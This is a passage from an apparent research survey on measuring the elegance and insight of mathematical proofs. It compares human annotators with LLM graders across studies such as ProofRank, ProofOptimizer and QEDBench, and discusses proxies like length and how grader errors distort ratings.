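A single expert may also find more than one answer reasonable. A mathematician could, for example, defend either pairing or induction as the more insightful proof of the sum formula. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy. The paper distinguishes a forced choice, where the rater must pick one answer, from a response set, where the rater marks every reasonable answer.

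Forcing a choice can change which LLM grader looks best. Suppose experts compare 100 pairs of proofs for insight, each pairing a shorter proof with a longer one. For simplicity, assume the experts all agree about which answers are defensible.

| Defensible answers | Pairs | Experts' forced choice | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the shorter proof | 40 | Shorter | Shorter | Shorter |
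| Only the longer proof | 20 | Longer | Longer | Shorter |
| Either proof | 40 | Shorter | Longer | Shorter |

Grader B always picks the shorter proof and matches the experts' forced choice on 80 pairs, while grader A matches it on only 60. But B gives an answer the experts would reject on 20 pairs, and A never does. B matches more often only because the experts break ties in favour of shorter proofs.

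The forced choices alone can't show this, because the experts would also have chosen the shorter proof 80 times if they had thought it was the only defensible answer on those 80 pairs. In that case, A would have made 40 real mistakes and B only 20.

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial LLMs on 11 rating tasks and found that standard validation could select a grader that performed as much as 31% worse than the one their method selected. When forced to choose whether a summary was fluent, a model that answered "no" would also have accepted "yes" between 10% and 53% of the time, depending on the model. On that task, GPT-3.5 Turbo looked best by one measure of agreement with people's forced choices, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo put the estimate off by a further 28 percentage points.

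However, the datasets contained only people's forced choices, so the researchers had to try different assumptions about which other answers people would have accepted. It is therefore uncertain how often this problem affects real validation studies.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a clearly defined option such as "tie", or collecting response sets, in which raters mark every answer they consider reasonable. If response sets are too expensive to collect for every item, collecting both a forced choice and a response set for about 100 items recovers most of the benefit. For proofs, a tie option may not be enough, since an expert who hesitates between a proof by pairing and one by induction doesn't necessarily think them equally insightful. It would still help to ask separately how well each proof explains the result and whether its ideas can be reused.

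### Recorded choices

Mathematicians also express preferences without being asked. They accept one answer on a question-and-answer site, merge a rewritten proof into a shared library, or choose one proof over another for a textbook. Breitenbach and Rizza cite Thomas Tymoczko, who argued that aesthetic judgements help determine which results go into research programmes and monographs. These recorded choices are easy to collect, and the people who made them had practical reasons to choose well.

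People may choose a proof for reasons other than elegance or insight. An author may use the induction proof of the sum formula because the chapter is about induction. A library maintainer may merge a proof because it compiles faster, and someone who asks a question online may accept the first answer that works. The person choosing may also never have seen the better proof. Recorded choices therefore show which proof suited someone's purpose among the options they knew about, and are most useful when that purpose and those options are also recorded.

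### Length as a proxy

A proxy is a measurable property used in place of a quality that is hard to measure. Length is the most tempting proxy for proofs because a computer can count it exactly. Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) trained a model to shorten Lean proofs in *ProofOptimizer*, aiming to make machine-written proofs easier to understand. One of their examples, a solution to a 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problem, ran to 4,357 lines. They measured length in tokens, the small units into which a program splits Lean code.

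Two versions of the training needed no human labels. In one, the model proposed four shorter versions of each of about 145,000 proofs, and Lean rejected the invalid ones. The researchers then trained the model on the shortest valid version of each proof, provided it was at least 20% shorter than the original, and repeated the process with the shortened proofs. The other used reinforcement learning, and the reward was the fraction of the proof that the model removed, or zero if the new proof was invalid.

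ProofOptimizer repeatedly shortened its own best version of each proof. This reduced proof length by an average of 87% for competition problems in the miniF2F collection and 57% for harder problems from the Putnam university competition, where one proof went from 1,097 tokens to 76.

It is less clear that the shorter proofs are better to read. Gu and colleagues found several that took Lean much longer to check, usually because brute force had replaced a more efficient method. For example, one short Lean command checks every whole number in a range separately. Hardy would have disliked such a proof however few tokens it used. The measure also excludes comments, so removing every explanation written for a human reader would not change a proof's measured length.

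When the researchers minimised Lean's checking effort instead of length, the short but slow proofs disappeared and the results were slightly longer. So which proof is best depends on the proxy used, and neither proxy measures insight. Length may still help to identify bloated proofs, since removing redundant steps rarely makes an argument worse. It becomes less reliable once a model is trained to minimise it, because the model will find ways to shorten proofs without making them clearer or more elegant.

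### Usefulness for solving related problems

Insight, as defined here, includes ideas that a reader can reuse. This part of insight could be tested more directly by giving someone a proof and seeing whether it helps them solve related problems.

*Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Consequence-Based Utility, a version of this test in which an LLM is the reader. It is meant to identify correct solutions to research questions that have no answer key.

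The procedure starts with a difficult question and several candidate solutions. An expert writes one or two neighbouring questions that use the same main idea and have known answers. The LLM then receives the original question and one candidate solution as an example, and tries to answer a neighbouring question. It makes many attempts, and the researchers repeat the process for every candidate. If there are m neighbouring questions with T attempts at each, and sᵢ of the attempts at question i succeed, the candidate's score is

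U = (s₁ + s₂ + ... + sₘ) / (mT)

With two neighbouring questions and ten attempts at each, a solution that leads to seven and five correct answers scores 12/20, or 0.6.

One original question reduces to counting objects called left cells in an algebraic structure named D₈. The correct answer is 11,504. One wrong solution starts correctly but then counts a different kind of object and gets 170. A neighbouring question requires the same count in another structure, E₇. An LLM that imitates the wrong solution will probably count the wrong objects again, so that solution should score badly even if its error is hard to spot.

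Son and colleagues tested this on 70 research-level questions, each with one expert solution and nine LLM solutions, four correct and five wrong. With GPT-OSS-120B as the reader, the top-ranked solution was correct 76% of the time, compared with 67% when the same model graded the solutions from 1 to 10. The expert's solution scored higher than the average wrong one on 83% of questions, compared with 49% under direct grading. The researchers suggest that direct grading undervalues experts' terse style.

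The method did worse than direct grading on a set of easier, competition-level problems because the model could often solve the neighbouring questions regardless of which solution it had read. Questions that are too hard also don't distinguish between the candidates.

All these results concern correctness. To measure reusable insight, the test would have to compare only correct proofs, where differences in score are likely to be smaller. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 50% requires nearly 400 attempts per proof. Researchers should also measure how often the reader succeeds without any proof. This wouldn't change the ranking of two proofs, but it would show whether either one helped.

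The neighbouring questions would need to change more. Son and colleagues asked for variants that become straightforward once the reader understands the original, and a model may solve some of these by copying the steps with new numbers. A test of insight needs problems that look different but can be solved with the same idea. The choice of problems could easily decide the result. The pairing proof will win if every problem asks for the sum of an evenly spaced list, and induction will win if they all ask for proofs of formulas for sums of squares and cubes. Someone who hasn't seen the competing proofs should therefore choose the problems, or sample them from a wide range. Many of the problems should ask for proofs, since a final answer is weak evidence that the reader understood the method.

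The score also depends on the reader. A strong model gains nothing from seeing induction again, though a student might gain a great deal, and a model may benefit from tedious detail that hinders an expert. The score also partly reflects clarity. Of 112 wrong solutions that scored well under direct grading but not on the usefulness test, 80 left out steps that a reader would need to reconstruct the argument. A correct proof as compressed as Zagier's sentence might score badly for the same reason, even though its idea is reusable. Before using a model's score as evidence of insight for people, researchers would need to randomly assign the same proofs to human readers, give them the same problems, and check whether the human and model rankings agree.

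## LLM graders compared with human annotators

In ProofRank, Petrov and colleagues asked people to compare correct solutions for elegance and insight. They also measured how often an LLM grader agrees with people, but only on two other qualities, so they didn't measure its agreement with people on elegance or insight.

### What ProofRank measures

Of the 382 problems, 241 come from IMO-AnswerBench, a collection of olympiad-style problems. Most of the others come from American high-school contests. Every problem has a single final answer, so solutions with wrong answers are easy to discard. A solution with the right answer can still have a gap in its argument, so GPT-OSS-120B also checks that each step follows from earlier ones or from standard facts. In a sample of 200 solutions, the two checks together were correct 93.5% of the time. Most of the errors were accepted solutions with a missing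 step, so a few of the proofs in the benchmark are probably incomplete.

Three of the five measures apply to individual proofs. The measure for conciseness is compressibility. An LLM rewrites the proof as briefly as it can without changing the argument, and the compressibility is

C = (words in the original) / (words in the shortened version)

A 600-word proof that an LLM shortens to 400 words has C = 1.5. Two proofs count as equally concise if their C values differ by no more than 10% of the larger one. C is fairer than a word count because it doesn't penalize a long proof whose argument needs the length. The averages ranged from 1.43 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 3.51 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which restated its goals and results so often that a typical solution could shrink by more than two thirds. The result depends slightly on which LLM does the shortening. Grok-4.1-Fast cut more aggressively than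 GPT-OSS-120B but produced nearly the same ranking.

Computational ease is how far a proof avoids long calculations, dense notation and lists of cases. A proof scores lower on cognitive simplicity if its key step is hard to think of, if it needs specialised tools, or if it combines several ideas. GPT-OSS-120B grades both by comparing proofs in pairs.

The remaining two measures describe the LLM that writes the proofs and cannot be used to decide which of two proofs is better. Diversity is how many different methods the LLM uses in four attempts at a problem, and adaptivity is how often it can produce a correct proof by a method the prompt specifies.

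### How people judged elegance and insight

Three of the authors and one outside annotator compared pairs of solutions. The outside annotator had experience at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and the authors had what the paper calls sufficient mathematical background. None took part as a research mathematician. The four made 112 judgements for each of five qualities, 90 by the authors and 22 by the outside annotator. The table shows how often two people agreed, with half credit if only one declared a tie.

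| Quality | Author with author | Outsider with author | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insightfulness | 87.0% | 81.8% | 85.1% |
| Elegance | 89.0% | 72.7% | 83.0% |
| Computational ease | 83.9% | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Cognitive simplicity | 80.1% | 81.8% | 80.7% |
| Conciseness | 57.6% | 59.1% | 58.2% |

The figures for elegance and insight are surprisingly high, given that two mathematicians would have agreed on only about 58% of the pairs in the comparison of eight attractive proofs. One reason for the difference is that ProofRank's annotators compared solutions to the same problem, where one solution may rely on lengthy algebra and the other on a shortcut.

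The human annotators also worked from written definitions. These described an elegant solution as one that feels "clean and unified", with a clever trick, a symmetry or a shortcut that avoids heavy calculation. An insightful solution shows why the result holds and leaves the reader with a reusable lesson. Both definitions included advice for close calls, such as choosing the solution with fewer moving parts. People who follow the same instructions will agree more often even if their own tastes differ. The 83.0% agreement is therefore evidence that people can apply this definition of elegance consistently, but weaker evidence that they would agree without it.

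The authors had also discussed the project with one another, so they brought in an outsider. On the three qualities that count towards the benchmark, the outsider agreed with the authors slightly more often than they agreed with one another. On elegance, the authors agreed with one another 89.0% of the time, but the outsider agreed with them only 72.7% of the time. The authors may have come to share a taste, but with only 22 pairs, a gap this large would appear by chance roughly one time in ten.

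Conciseness had the lowest agreement, although it sounds like the most objective of the five. The annotators found that solutions were often wordy in different ways. In one pair, GLM-5's solution used three names for the same quantity, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's padded its steps with remarks such as "All solutions hold perfectly without error". The annotators disagreed about which was more verbose.

### A longer proof that both annotators preferred

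One published comparison uses a problem about rooks on an n × n grid. Each rook attacks the nearest rook, if there is one, in each of four directions: left, right, up and down. The problem is to find the largest number of rooks that can be placed on a 2025 × 2025 grid so that no rook attacks four others.

Filling the border works, since a corner rook attacks two others and any other border rook attacks three. The border has 4n − 4 squares, which is 8,096 here. The hard part is proving that no arrangement has more rooks. Both solutions start from the same observation that every rook must be the first or last rook in its row or column.

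The shorter solution, written by Gemini 3 Flash in 526 words, counts these end rooks. Each row has at most two, and so does each column, so there are at most 2n + 2n = 4n rooks. But the two at the ends of the top occupied row are also the topmost in their columns, so this counts them twice. It also counts the two at the ends of the bottom occupied row twice. Removing the four duplicates leaves 4n − 4. The written proof needs two overlapping sets, a formula for the size of their union, and some care with rows that contain only one rook.

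The longer solution, written by Step-3.5-Flash in 653 words, starts with the rooks that are not on the border. Each is the outermost rook in some direction along its row or column, so the border square in that direction must be empty. This square is different for each interior rook, because only one rook can be, say, the leftmost in a given row. There are therefore at least as many empty border squares as interior rooks, and the total number of rooks can't exceed the number of border squares. On a 3 × 3 grid, for example, a rook in the middle requires an empty square next to it, so the maximum is still eight.

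Two annotators compared the solutions independently and agreed on all five qualities, with no ties. They found the longer solution more verbose, but also more elegant and insightful. They found the shorter one more conceptually complex and more computational.

Both annotators likely preferred the longer proof because the reader can imagine sliding each interior rook outwards to its own empty border square, which shows directly that the border arrangement can't be beaten. In the shorter proof, the −4 appears as a correction for double counting. An LLM grader that always picked the shorter proof would have disagreed with both annotators on elegance and on insight.

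The annotators disagreed about which of two other solutions to the same problem was conceptually more complex. GLM-5 used the border idea again but wrote it as a formal mapping from interior rooks to empty border squares, with several cases. GPT-5.4 gave each rook a "defect", which is 3 minus the number of rooks it attacks. If m rooks occupy r rows and c columns, the defects add up to 2r + 2c − m. The top and bottom occupied rows contribute at least 2 each, so m is at most 2r + 2c − 4, which is at most 4n − 4. One annotator found the formal mapping more complex, and the other the defect argument. Petrov and colleagues attribute this to the reader's background, since some people struggle with formal bookkeeping and others with an abstract quantity whose purpose becomes clear only at the end.

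### The comparison that is missing

In ProofRank, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with Petrov and colleagues' judgements 85.3% of the time on cognitive simplicity and 82.1% on computational ease. The authors report no such figure for elegance or insightfulness and left both out of the benchmark's ratings. ProofRank therefore provides no direct evidence that an LLM grader can tell which of two proofs people will find more elegant or insightful. *ProofJudge* (Caldwell, 2026) tests LLM graders on five qualities of Lean proofs, but not on elegance or insight.

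The missing test would take little work because the human verdicts already exist. An LLM would only need to judge the same pairs, with instructions for elegance and insight. The human ceiling for elegance is about 91% if two people agree 83.0% of the time, or about 84% if the outsider's 72.7% is closer to the true rate.

The two published figures are encouraging but imprecise. On cognitive simplicity, the grader's 85.3% is above the 80.7% agreement between people and a little below the ceiling of about 89%. On computational ease, its 82.1% is below both the 84.8% agreement between people and the ceiling of about 92%. With 90 judgements, each of the grader's figures could easily be off by seven or eight percentage points, so the grader may be slightly better or slightly worse than a person at applying these two definitions.

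The test may have overstated how well the grader agrees with people. Petrov and colleagues used their validation experiments to refine the grader's prompts, and if those experiments included the same human verdicts, the final agreement rates are too high. The grader and the annotators also worked from similar instructions. For cognitive simplicity, both were told to consider how ingenious the main idea is, how specialised the tools are, and how hard it is to combine the ideas. High agreement shows that the model can apply these criteria much as people do, but a mathematician asked only which proof is simpler might use different ones.

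The comparison with people is also not quite equal, because the human rates come only from pairs that two people judged. Many of those pairs contained similar solutions, which Petrov and colleagues suggest may be why the grader's figures look so good. In one such pair, about an 11-sided polygon, both solutions used the same method and led to the same quadratic equation. Both annotators rated them equal on computational ease, but the grader rated one as computationally heavier, most likely because its calculations were written out at greater length and in numbered steps.

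GPT-OSS-120B is a weak model by the standards of late 2026. It produced an acceptable solution to 41.1% of ProofRank's problems, compared with 93.4% for GPT-5.6-Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, and stronger models have appeared since. Petrov and colleagues chose it to check solutions largely because it was cheap to run. A grader is given the finished proofs and doesn't need to solve the problem, but a model that understands the mathematics better may well notice more. A study with a current model could give quite different results.

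### Can simplicity or light computation stand in for elegance?

The missing comparison matters more because the qualities that ProofRank grades are not closely tied to elegance and insight. In the annotators' verdicts, computational ease correlated with elegance at 0.51, and cognitive simplicity correlated with insightfulness at 0.28. Conciseness was essentially unrelated to any of the other qualities.

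These correlations are easier to interpret as agreement rates. If there are no ties and each solution is equally likely to win, a correlation of r means two verdicts match (1 + r)/2 of the time. The solution judged to have lighter computation would then also be judged more elegant about 75% of the time, and the one judged simpler would be judged more insightful 64% of the time.

A person's own verdicts on computational ease and elegance have a correlation of 0.51, but the grader adds its own errors. Its 82.1% agreement on computational ease corresponds to a correlation of 0.64. If its errors are unrelated to elegance, its verdicts on computational ease have a correlation of about 0.64 × 0.51 = 0.33 with a person's verdicts on elegance, so the two would match about 66% of the time. The same calculation for cognitive simplicity and insightfulness gives 60%. Both rates are better than guessing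 but lower than the outsider's agreement with the authors, which was 73% on elegance and 82% on insightfulness.

The link between elegance and computation is partly built into the instructions, because the annotators' definition of elegance mentions avoiding heavy calculation. Still, the 0.51 suggests that at least one kind of simplicity goes with elegance among solutions to the same competition problem. This helps answer a question that the survey by Inglis and Aberdein left open, whether the simpler of two proofs of the same theorem tends to be more elegant.

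Cognitive simplicity is a doubtful substitute for elegance because the grader's prompt counts an "aha" step as added complexity, while the annotators' instructions count an "aha" moment in favour of elegance. The trick in a proof like Zagier's one-sentence proof would therefore raise its elegance score but lower its simplicity score. The prompt for computational ease explicitly excludes elegance and insight from the grader's assessment.

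A problem about stickers on a die shows how ease of computation can mislead. Joanne rolls a die six times. After the first roll she puts sticker 1 on the top face, after the second roll sticker 2, and so on, covering any sticker already there. If stickers 2, 4 and 6 are all visible at the end, what is the probability that exactly one face is blank?

Qwen3.5-397B's solution starts from the fact that exactly one face is blank when one face comes up twice and four others come up once. There are 15 possible pairs of rolls for the repeated face, but six of them would cover sticker 2 or 4, which leaves nine. Multiplying by the ways to choose and arrange the faces gives 6,480 sequences out of 14,400, or 9/20. GPT-5.4 instead fixes the three faces that receive stickers 2, 4 and 6, then counts the ways the other three rolls can use exactly two of the remaining faces, adding and subtracting overlapping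 cases.

Both annotators found GPT-5.4's solution more verbose and heavier in computation, but also more elegant and more insightful. A grader that used light computation as a sign of elegance would have chosen the other solution. Some mathematicians might have chosen it too, since "15 pairs minus six forbidden ones" is a neat way to do the count, so the two annotators' agreement doesn't show that all mathematicians would agree.

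### Scores out of ten and word counts

Petrov and colleagues also tried cheaper methods. In one, the LLM used a rubric to score each solution separately from 0 to 10. To score cognitive simplicity, it had to find the hardest concept in the solution and place it on a scale from middle-school mathematics through olympiad level to advanced research. The table shows how often each method agreed with the human annotators.

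| Quality | Method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive simplicity | Pairwise comparison | 85.3% |
| Cognitive simplicity | Absolute rating | 66.1% |
| Computational ease | Pairwise comparison | 82.1% |
| Computational ease | Absolute rating | 66.7% |
| Conciseness | Compressibility | 59.9% |
| Conciseness | Word count | 42.3% |

Pairwise comparison did better than rubric scoring by 15 to 19 percentage points. Petrov and colleagues think the model lacked background knowledge needed to apply the rubric, such as what a student learns at each stage, and that fixed rules missed too many special cases. Ties may also explain some of the gap, because two solutions that both score 7 earn at most half credit when a person prefers one of them. The annotators also began with scores, rating each quality from 0 to 5, but switched to comparisons because the ratings were too noisy to support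 any conclusion.

This is good evidence for using pairwise comparisons to choose between proofs. The result may be weaker for elegance, since the experiment covered only two qualities, one LLM and one set of rubrics. A better rubric might also have narrowed the gap.

Word counts correctly predicted which solution people would call more concise only 42.3% of the time, though this is close enough to 50% that chance could explain the difference. The two solutions to the sticker problem differed by only about 60 words, yet both annotators were certain which was more verbose. They were apparently judging how much each sentence contributed. Compressibility is an attempt to measure the same thing, and it agreed with people 59.9% of the time, about as often as they agreed with one another. But people agreed so little on conciseness that this rate is easy to match.

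### Asking for a particular style

ProofRank's main ratings come from one neutral prompt. To test whether LLMs can change their style on request, Petrov and colleagues gave 11 of them extra instructions and had GPT-OSS-120B compare the new solutions with the old ones. The win rates in the table are inferred from the changes in rating and estimate how often an LLM's new solutions would beat its own solutions under the neutral prompt. Changes in accuracy are in percentage points.

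| Request | Median change in rating | Implied win rate | Median change in accuracy | Worst change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler ideas | +66 | 54% | −1.8 | −14.7 |
| More sophisticated ideas | −262 | 34% | −1.1 | −11.8 |
| Less computation | +250 | 65% | −2.3 | −13.4 |
| More computation | −181 | 39% | +0.5 | −13.4 |
| Concise | +634 | 83% | −5.5 | −15.6 |
| Very concise | +1,114 | 94% | −10.9 | −31.7 |

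Nearly every LLM's proofs shifted in the requested direction. This supports the validity of the measures, because a grader that chose at random, or always by position, would not have detected the changes. But every rating comes from an LLM. The experiment shows that the models writing the proofs and the model grading them apply "less computation" similarly, and human readers might not notice the same differences.

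Asking for greater sophistication, in the form of a clever key idea or a non-obvious reformulation, lowered the rating for cognitive simplicity by a median of 262 points. These qualities are much of what the annotators' instructions called elegant, so a model trained to score well on cognitive simplicity might learn to avoid the clever ideas that make some proofs elegant.

Asking GPT-5.6-Sol to be very concise reduced its accuracy from 93.4% to about 62%. Petrov and colleagues attribute this to LLMs skipping difficult steps or stating them without proof. The loss may be somewhat exaggerated, because the very concise prompt dropped the usual instructions not to skip computations and to keep the proof self-contained, but the completeness checker was still told that the author had received them. The milder request for concision produced more than half of the median rating gain with half the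 loss of accuracy.

DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy fell by more than 11 points under all six instructions, while Gemini 3 Flash's rose slightly under each. The ranking of the LLMs changed little under five of the instructions, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.94. It changed more under the request for more sophisticated ideas, where the correlation was 0.57. The LLMs' ratings for cognitive simplicity were already close together, so small shifts were enough to reorder them.

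### What makes a problem interesting

*A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025) compares how interesting people and LLMs find mathematics problems, looking at how opinions vary as well as at the average. This is a direct comparison on a subjective quality, but the study covers problems rather than proofs, so it can't show whether LLMs recognise an elegant argument.

The researchers recruited 63 people with college mathematics experience through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person saw ten of 18 competition problems, thought about each for at least a minute, and rated how interesting and how difficult it was from 0 to 100. Some of the 18 were altered versions of the original problems, with larger numbers or fewer steps, for example. Twelve LLMs rated the same problems 20 times each.

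The squared correlation (R²) between an LLM's average ratings and people's average ratings ranged from 0.48 to 0.78. The R² between two random halves of the human participants was 0.72, which Mishra and colleagues treat as the limit on what a model could explain. The split-half correction raises this limit to about 0.92, so even the best model had room to improve.

Some of the agreement was also easy to achieve, because one of the 18 problems was "What is 28 + 13?", which the researchers included to catch careless participants. Rating this problem as dull raises any rater's correlation, just as the two weakest arguments raised agreement in the study of nine proofs.

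Interest and difficulty ratings were also more closely related for most of the LLMs than for people. The average R² between the two was 0.47 within one person's ratings, but above 0.8 for most of the LLMs. These models may have been rating difficulty when asked to rate interest, and a high correlation with people's average ratings can hide this validity problem. The true difference is probably somewhat smaller, because the LLM ratings were averaged over 20 responses, which removes noise that remains in a single person's ratings.

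Mishra and colleagues compared the spread of opinions using the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the ratings in one set would have to move to match the other set. If three people rate a problem 20, 50 and 80, and a model rates it 50 three times, both sets average 50, but the distance is 20 because two of the three ratings have to move 30 points.

| Rater | Distance from people's ratings | R² between interest and difficulty |
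|---|---|---|
| People (one half against the other) | 9.5 | 0.47 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 12.4 | 0.41 |
| Mistral 24B Instruct | 15.6 | 0.87 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 18.3 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 | 21.2 | 0.86 |
| o3 | 21.9 | 0.96 |

Mistral 7B's ratings were the closest to people's, although it was one of the smallest and weakest models in the study. GPT-5 and o3 were among the furthest away, so being better at mathematics doesn't guarantee more human-like ratings. However, much of the variety in Mistral 7B's ratings may have been noise that happened to have about the same spread as human opinion. The researchers had set the models to sample words fairly randomly, and when they reduced the randomness, Mistral 7B's distance from the human ratings rose from 12.4 to 19.0.

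Combining models worked better. The best combination, three Mistral models and o3, had a distance of 9.07, about the same as between two groups of people. The researchers found it by searching every combination of the 12 models, so at least one was likely to do well by luck, but the distance was still 9.13 when they chose combinations on some problems and tested them on the rest. For proofs, this suggests that repeated verdicts from one LLM are a poor substitute for a panel of mathematicians, and that a mixture of different models might be a better one.

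Mishra and colleagues also surveyed 48 contestants at the 2024 IMO about what makes a problem interesting. The contestants rated the importance of 11 possible reasons, including "The solution is elegant", on a four-point scale from "not important" to "very important". For every reason, their ratings covered the whole scale. Most LLMs gave only one or two different ratings for each reason, even when asked 50 times. Only Mistral 7B and Mistral 24B reflected the contestants' ratings well.

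Each contestant then rated four olympiad problems and ticked the reasons that applied. The three most common reasons for finding a problem interesting were an elegant solution, a simple and elegant statement, and a solution that needs no sophisticated techniques. Most problems had only one or two ratings, too few for a comparison with the models. The survey shows that elegance matters to strong young problem-solvers and that LLMs describe its importance differently, but neither the contestants nor the models were asked to compare the elegance of two solutions.

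In a further experiment, another 30 people rated 24 problems that LLMs had written. The model that agreed with them best, GPT-OSS-120B, had a correlation of only 0.34 with their ratings, which was not statistically significant. On the problems written or adapted by people, the correlations had been between 0.69 and 0.88. Models that did well on one set did not tend to do well on the other. Part of the drop probably comes from the choice of problems, since the new set had no equivalent of "28 + 13", and from having fewer people rate each problem. Still, a grader tested on human mathematics may not agree with people equally well about mathematics written by LLMs, including proofs.

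## How errors, order, length and authorship distort ratings

An LLM grader's rating of a proof's elegance may partly depend on other things, such as a gap that makes the proof shorter or the proof's position in the prompt. Researchers have mostly studied these effects in other kinds of grading, such as checking correctness and comparing summaries, so most of the evidence about elegance is indirect.

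### Wrong proofs that look simple

A proof that skips the hardest step is shorter and easier to read than one that includes it. Petrov and colleagues noticed that when LLMs can't solve a problem, they often write proofs that look elegant but are wrong. To measure the effect, they reran ProofRank and dropped the correctness check for every measure except adaptivity, which requires correct solutions.

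The ratings of the five most accurate LLMs fell in 18 of 20 cases (five LLMs on four measures). The two exceptions were the conciseness ratings of the two wordiest Gemini models, which rose. The ratings of the other eight LLMs rose in 26 of 32 cases. Ratings on each measure always average 1200, so some had to rise if others fell, but the gains went mostly to the less accurate LLMs.

| LLM | Accuracy | Computational ease, correct only | Computational ease, all solutions | Cognitive simplicity, correct only | Cognitive simplicity, all solutions |
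|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 93.4% | 1609 | 1233 | 1256 | 1066 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.3% | 1566 | 1311 | 1338 | 1172 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 34.3% | 1151 | 1477 | 1145 | 1287 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 31.4% | 990 | 1305 | 1184 | 1362 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 29.3% | 1414 | 1473 | 1215 | 1385 |

By the Bradley–Terry formula, GPT-5.6-Sol would beat Step-3.5-Flash on computational ease 76% of the time among correct solutions, but only 35% among all solutions. Step-3.5-Flash's wrong solutions often consisted of high-level arguments that didn't work.

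Checking only the final answer did not remove the distortion. Of the 52 changes in rating, 50 went in the same direction as with no check, though 39 were smaller. Gemini 3 Flash's rating rose even more than with no check, so the solutions that inflated its rating most were those that reached the right answer without justifying it.

The rerun didn't cover elegance or insight. Ratings of elegance would probably suffer in the same way, though, because the annotators' definition of elegance rewards shortcuts that avoid heavy calculation, and an invalid shortcut avoids it just as well as a valid one.

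### How well LLM graders find errors

Researchers can control for errors by discarding wrong proofs before comparing the rest. Lean can check formal proofs. An LLM usually has to check informal ones, and researchers can compare its judgments with those of experts.

LLM graders pass many wrong proofs at university level. For *QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours grading LLM-written proofs for 272 problems from advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses. Seven LLM graders scored the same proofs. The experts passed 67.7% of them, while Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%. Of the proofs the experts failed, Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%, and even GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest grader, passed 38.0%. These figures imply that the experts had failed about one in six of the proofs GPT-5.2 Pro passed.

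In complex analysis, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3 were stricter than the experts rather than more lenient. They scored proofs about 0.15 lower on a scale from 0 to 1, apparently because they penalised routine steps that experts accept without a written derivation. Using such graders to filter proofs could remove the terse ones that experts find most elegant.

Results on competition problems look better. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) collected expert verdicts on 5,062 LLM-written proofs. On a test set of 292 proofs, GPT-5 matched the human verdict 89.3% of the time, and two experts agreed on 90.4% of the proofs they both graded. The researchers estimate that each expert errs about 5% of the time.

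Scoring proofs in more detail is harder, but a marking scheme helps a lot. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, introduced ProofBench, in which experts scored 435 solutions to competition problems from 0 to 7. With only general instructions, six LLM graders gave scores that were too high by an average of 0.9 to 2.6 points, depending on the grader. When they also received a marking scheme listing the steps that earn points on each problem, their average errors ranged from 0.4 points too low to 1.0 too high.

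LLM graders don't always repeat their verdicts. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested six LLMs on competition proofs that experts had graded, asking each model the same question three times. The smaller models gave three identical verdicts less often than the larger ones, by up to 25 percentage points. Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's success rates on correct and on wrong proofs, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

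Prompting GPT-5.2 to check proofs strictly, step by step, lowered its balanced accuracy by about 27 points because it rejected many correct proofs.

Naik and colleagues describe two common ways in which a grader misses an error. It either repeats the flawed reasoning and approves it, or fills in a missing argument without reporting the gap. The second is particularly bad for ratings of elegance, because the grader may credit a proof for being short after supplying the argument it left out.

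Combining several verdicts reduces these errors. Naik and colleagues asked a model twelve times, using eight different prompts, and accepted a proof if at least eight of the answers were favourable. This raised balanced accuracy by up to 9.1 points and consistency by up to 15.9. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave three inexpensive models a reference solution and accepted a proof only if all three passed it. In a test on 1,000 competition solutions, human graders had failed about one in seven of the proofs this method accepted. A filtered collection will therefore contain some wrong proofs, and the rerun of ProofRank suggests that these will tend to look simpler than they should.

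*AdvancedMathBench* (July 2026) found that frontier models still miss critical errors in advanced proofs. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (October 2026) introduces a test in which people insert subtle errors, such as an unjustified use of a lemma, into solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Researchers could test elegance ratings in a similar way, by deleting the key step from a correct proof and asking the grader to compare the two versions. If the grader often called the broken proof more elegant, its ratings would need a separate correctness check.

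### Why success at correctness does not carry over to elegance

Elegance is harder to grade than correctness. A grader can reject a proof as incorrect after finding one serious error, and a marking scheme can list the steps the proof needs. There is no such list for elegance, and recognising an unexpectedly efficient argument requires comparing it with an ordinary argument for the same theorem. Experts also agree less about elegance, so there is less reliable data for training or testing a grader.

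LLMs trained to write proofs aren't necessarily good at checking them. In *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026), LLMs had to choose between a correct Lean proof and a wrong one in 250 pairs, and a choice counted only if it was right in both orders. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 59.8% of the pairs. The best model trained specifically to write Lean proofs succeeded on 24.4%, about what coin flips would achieve under this rule. Similarly, LLMs that check proofs well may not be good judges of elegance and insight.

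A detailed rubric may not make up for this. Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter rubric that penalised using advanced theorems without deriving them, which is close to asking whether a proof uses more advanced results than it needs. The correlation between its scores and the experts' fell only from 0.69 to 0.67. The experts had used the more general rubric, so a grader that fully applied the stricter one should have diverged more from their scores, unless few of the proofs used such theorems. A rubric for elegance could likewise change a grader's scores less than its author expects.

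### Order of presentation

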